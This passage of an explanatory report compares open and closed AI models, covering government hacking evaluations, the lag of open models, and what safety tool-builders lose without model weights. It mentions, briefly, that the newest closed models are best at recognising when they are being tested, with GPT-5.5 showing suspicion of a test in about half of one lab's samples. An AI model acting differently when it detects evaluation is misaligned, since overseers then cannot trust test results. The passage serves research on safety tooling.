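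AISI considers its evidence on long attacks weaker than its evidence on short tasks because it tested fewer long attacks. Its longest-running example is a simulated corporate network where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it was released.

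This suggests that restricting a dangerous capability in 2026 gave defenders roughly four to eight months to prepare. AISI found that the gap between open and closed models on hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months during most of 2025, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Neither trend is a reliable guide to the next model. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If Epoch's October figure is right, GLM-5.3 was still at the level of closed models from around January or February.

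### What tool-makers lose while the strongest models stay closed

Community developers whose tools need access to a model's weights have to work on open models, which are some months behind the closed ones, and the newest models may most need study. Li and colleagues found that the newest model in each closed family was the best at recognising tests. A detector for evaluation awareness that works on an open model from the spring might miss subtler signs in a closed model from the autumn, and its makers couldn't check without that model's weights.

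Waiting for an open model doesn't fully solve the problem, because it isn't the same model as the closed one. Kimi K2.6 may score about as well as a closed model from November, but it was trained differently and could reach the same score in a different way. An interpretability researcher who wants to know why GPT-5.5 showed suspicion of a test in about half of Apollo's samples can't find out by studying Kimi.

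Small groups wait longer still, because they need hardware as well as a download. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights would take up 640 gigabytes, filling eight NVIDIA H100 chips and leaving no memory for running the model. Compressing the weights to one byte each would halve that, but a compressed model may not behave quite like the original. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within about a year. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the rector of the United Nations University says that an open licence doesn't put a model within reach of people in poorer countries who lack the data, computing power and expertise to run it.

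The makers of test frameworks and behaviour audits lose much less. Inspect and Petri can test a closed model on the day it becomes available, and a guardrail can screen the messages going into and out of it. These tool-makers need the company to provide a reliable hosted service, preferably one that returns probabilities, keeps old versions available and doesn't store their questions.

### How much tooling depends on open release

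Nobody appears to have measured how much open release helps the community build safety tools. François and colleagues list many tools that use open models, but they don't estimate how many would have been impossible, slower to build or worse without them. They also count closed tools that protect open models and open tools that work with closed models, so the list alone doesn't show how much open release helped. The growth of open models doesn't show this either. The number of repositories for generative models on Hugging Face rose from 160,000 in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024, but most of those have nothing to do with safety.

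The effect of open release on community-built safety tools was still unsettled in 2026. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), a workshop report, lists open evaluation systems and ways to measure degrees of openness among the research still to be done.

Researchers could take a sample of safety tools and determine what access to the model each one needs. Some, like Gemma Scope, plainly require the weights of the model they examine. Others might work just as well through an ordinary API, even if their developers used open weights because they were free and convenient. To find out, researchers would need to build the same tool once with full access and once through a hosted service, then compare how well the two versions work on new cases.
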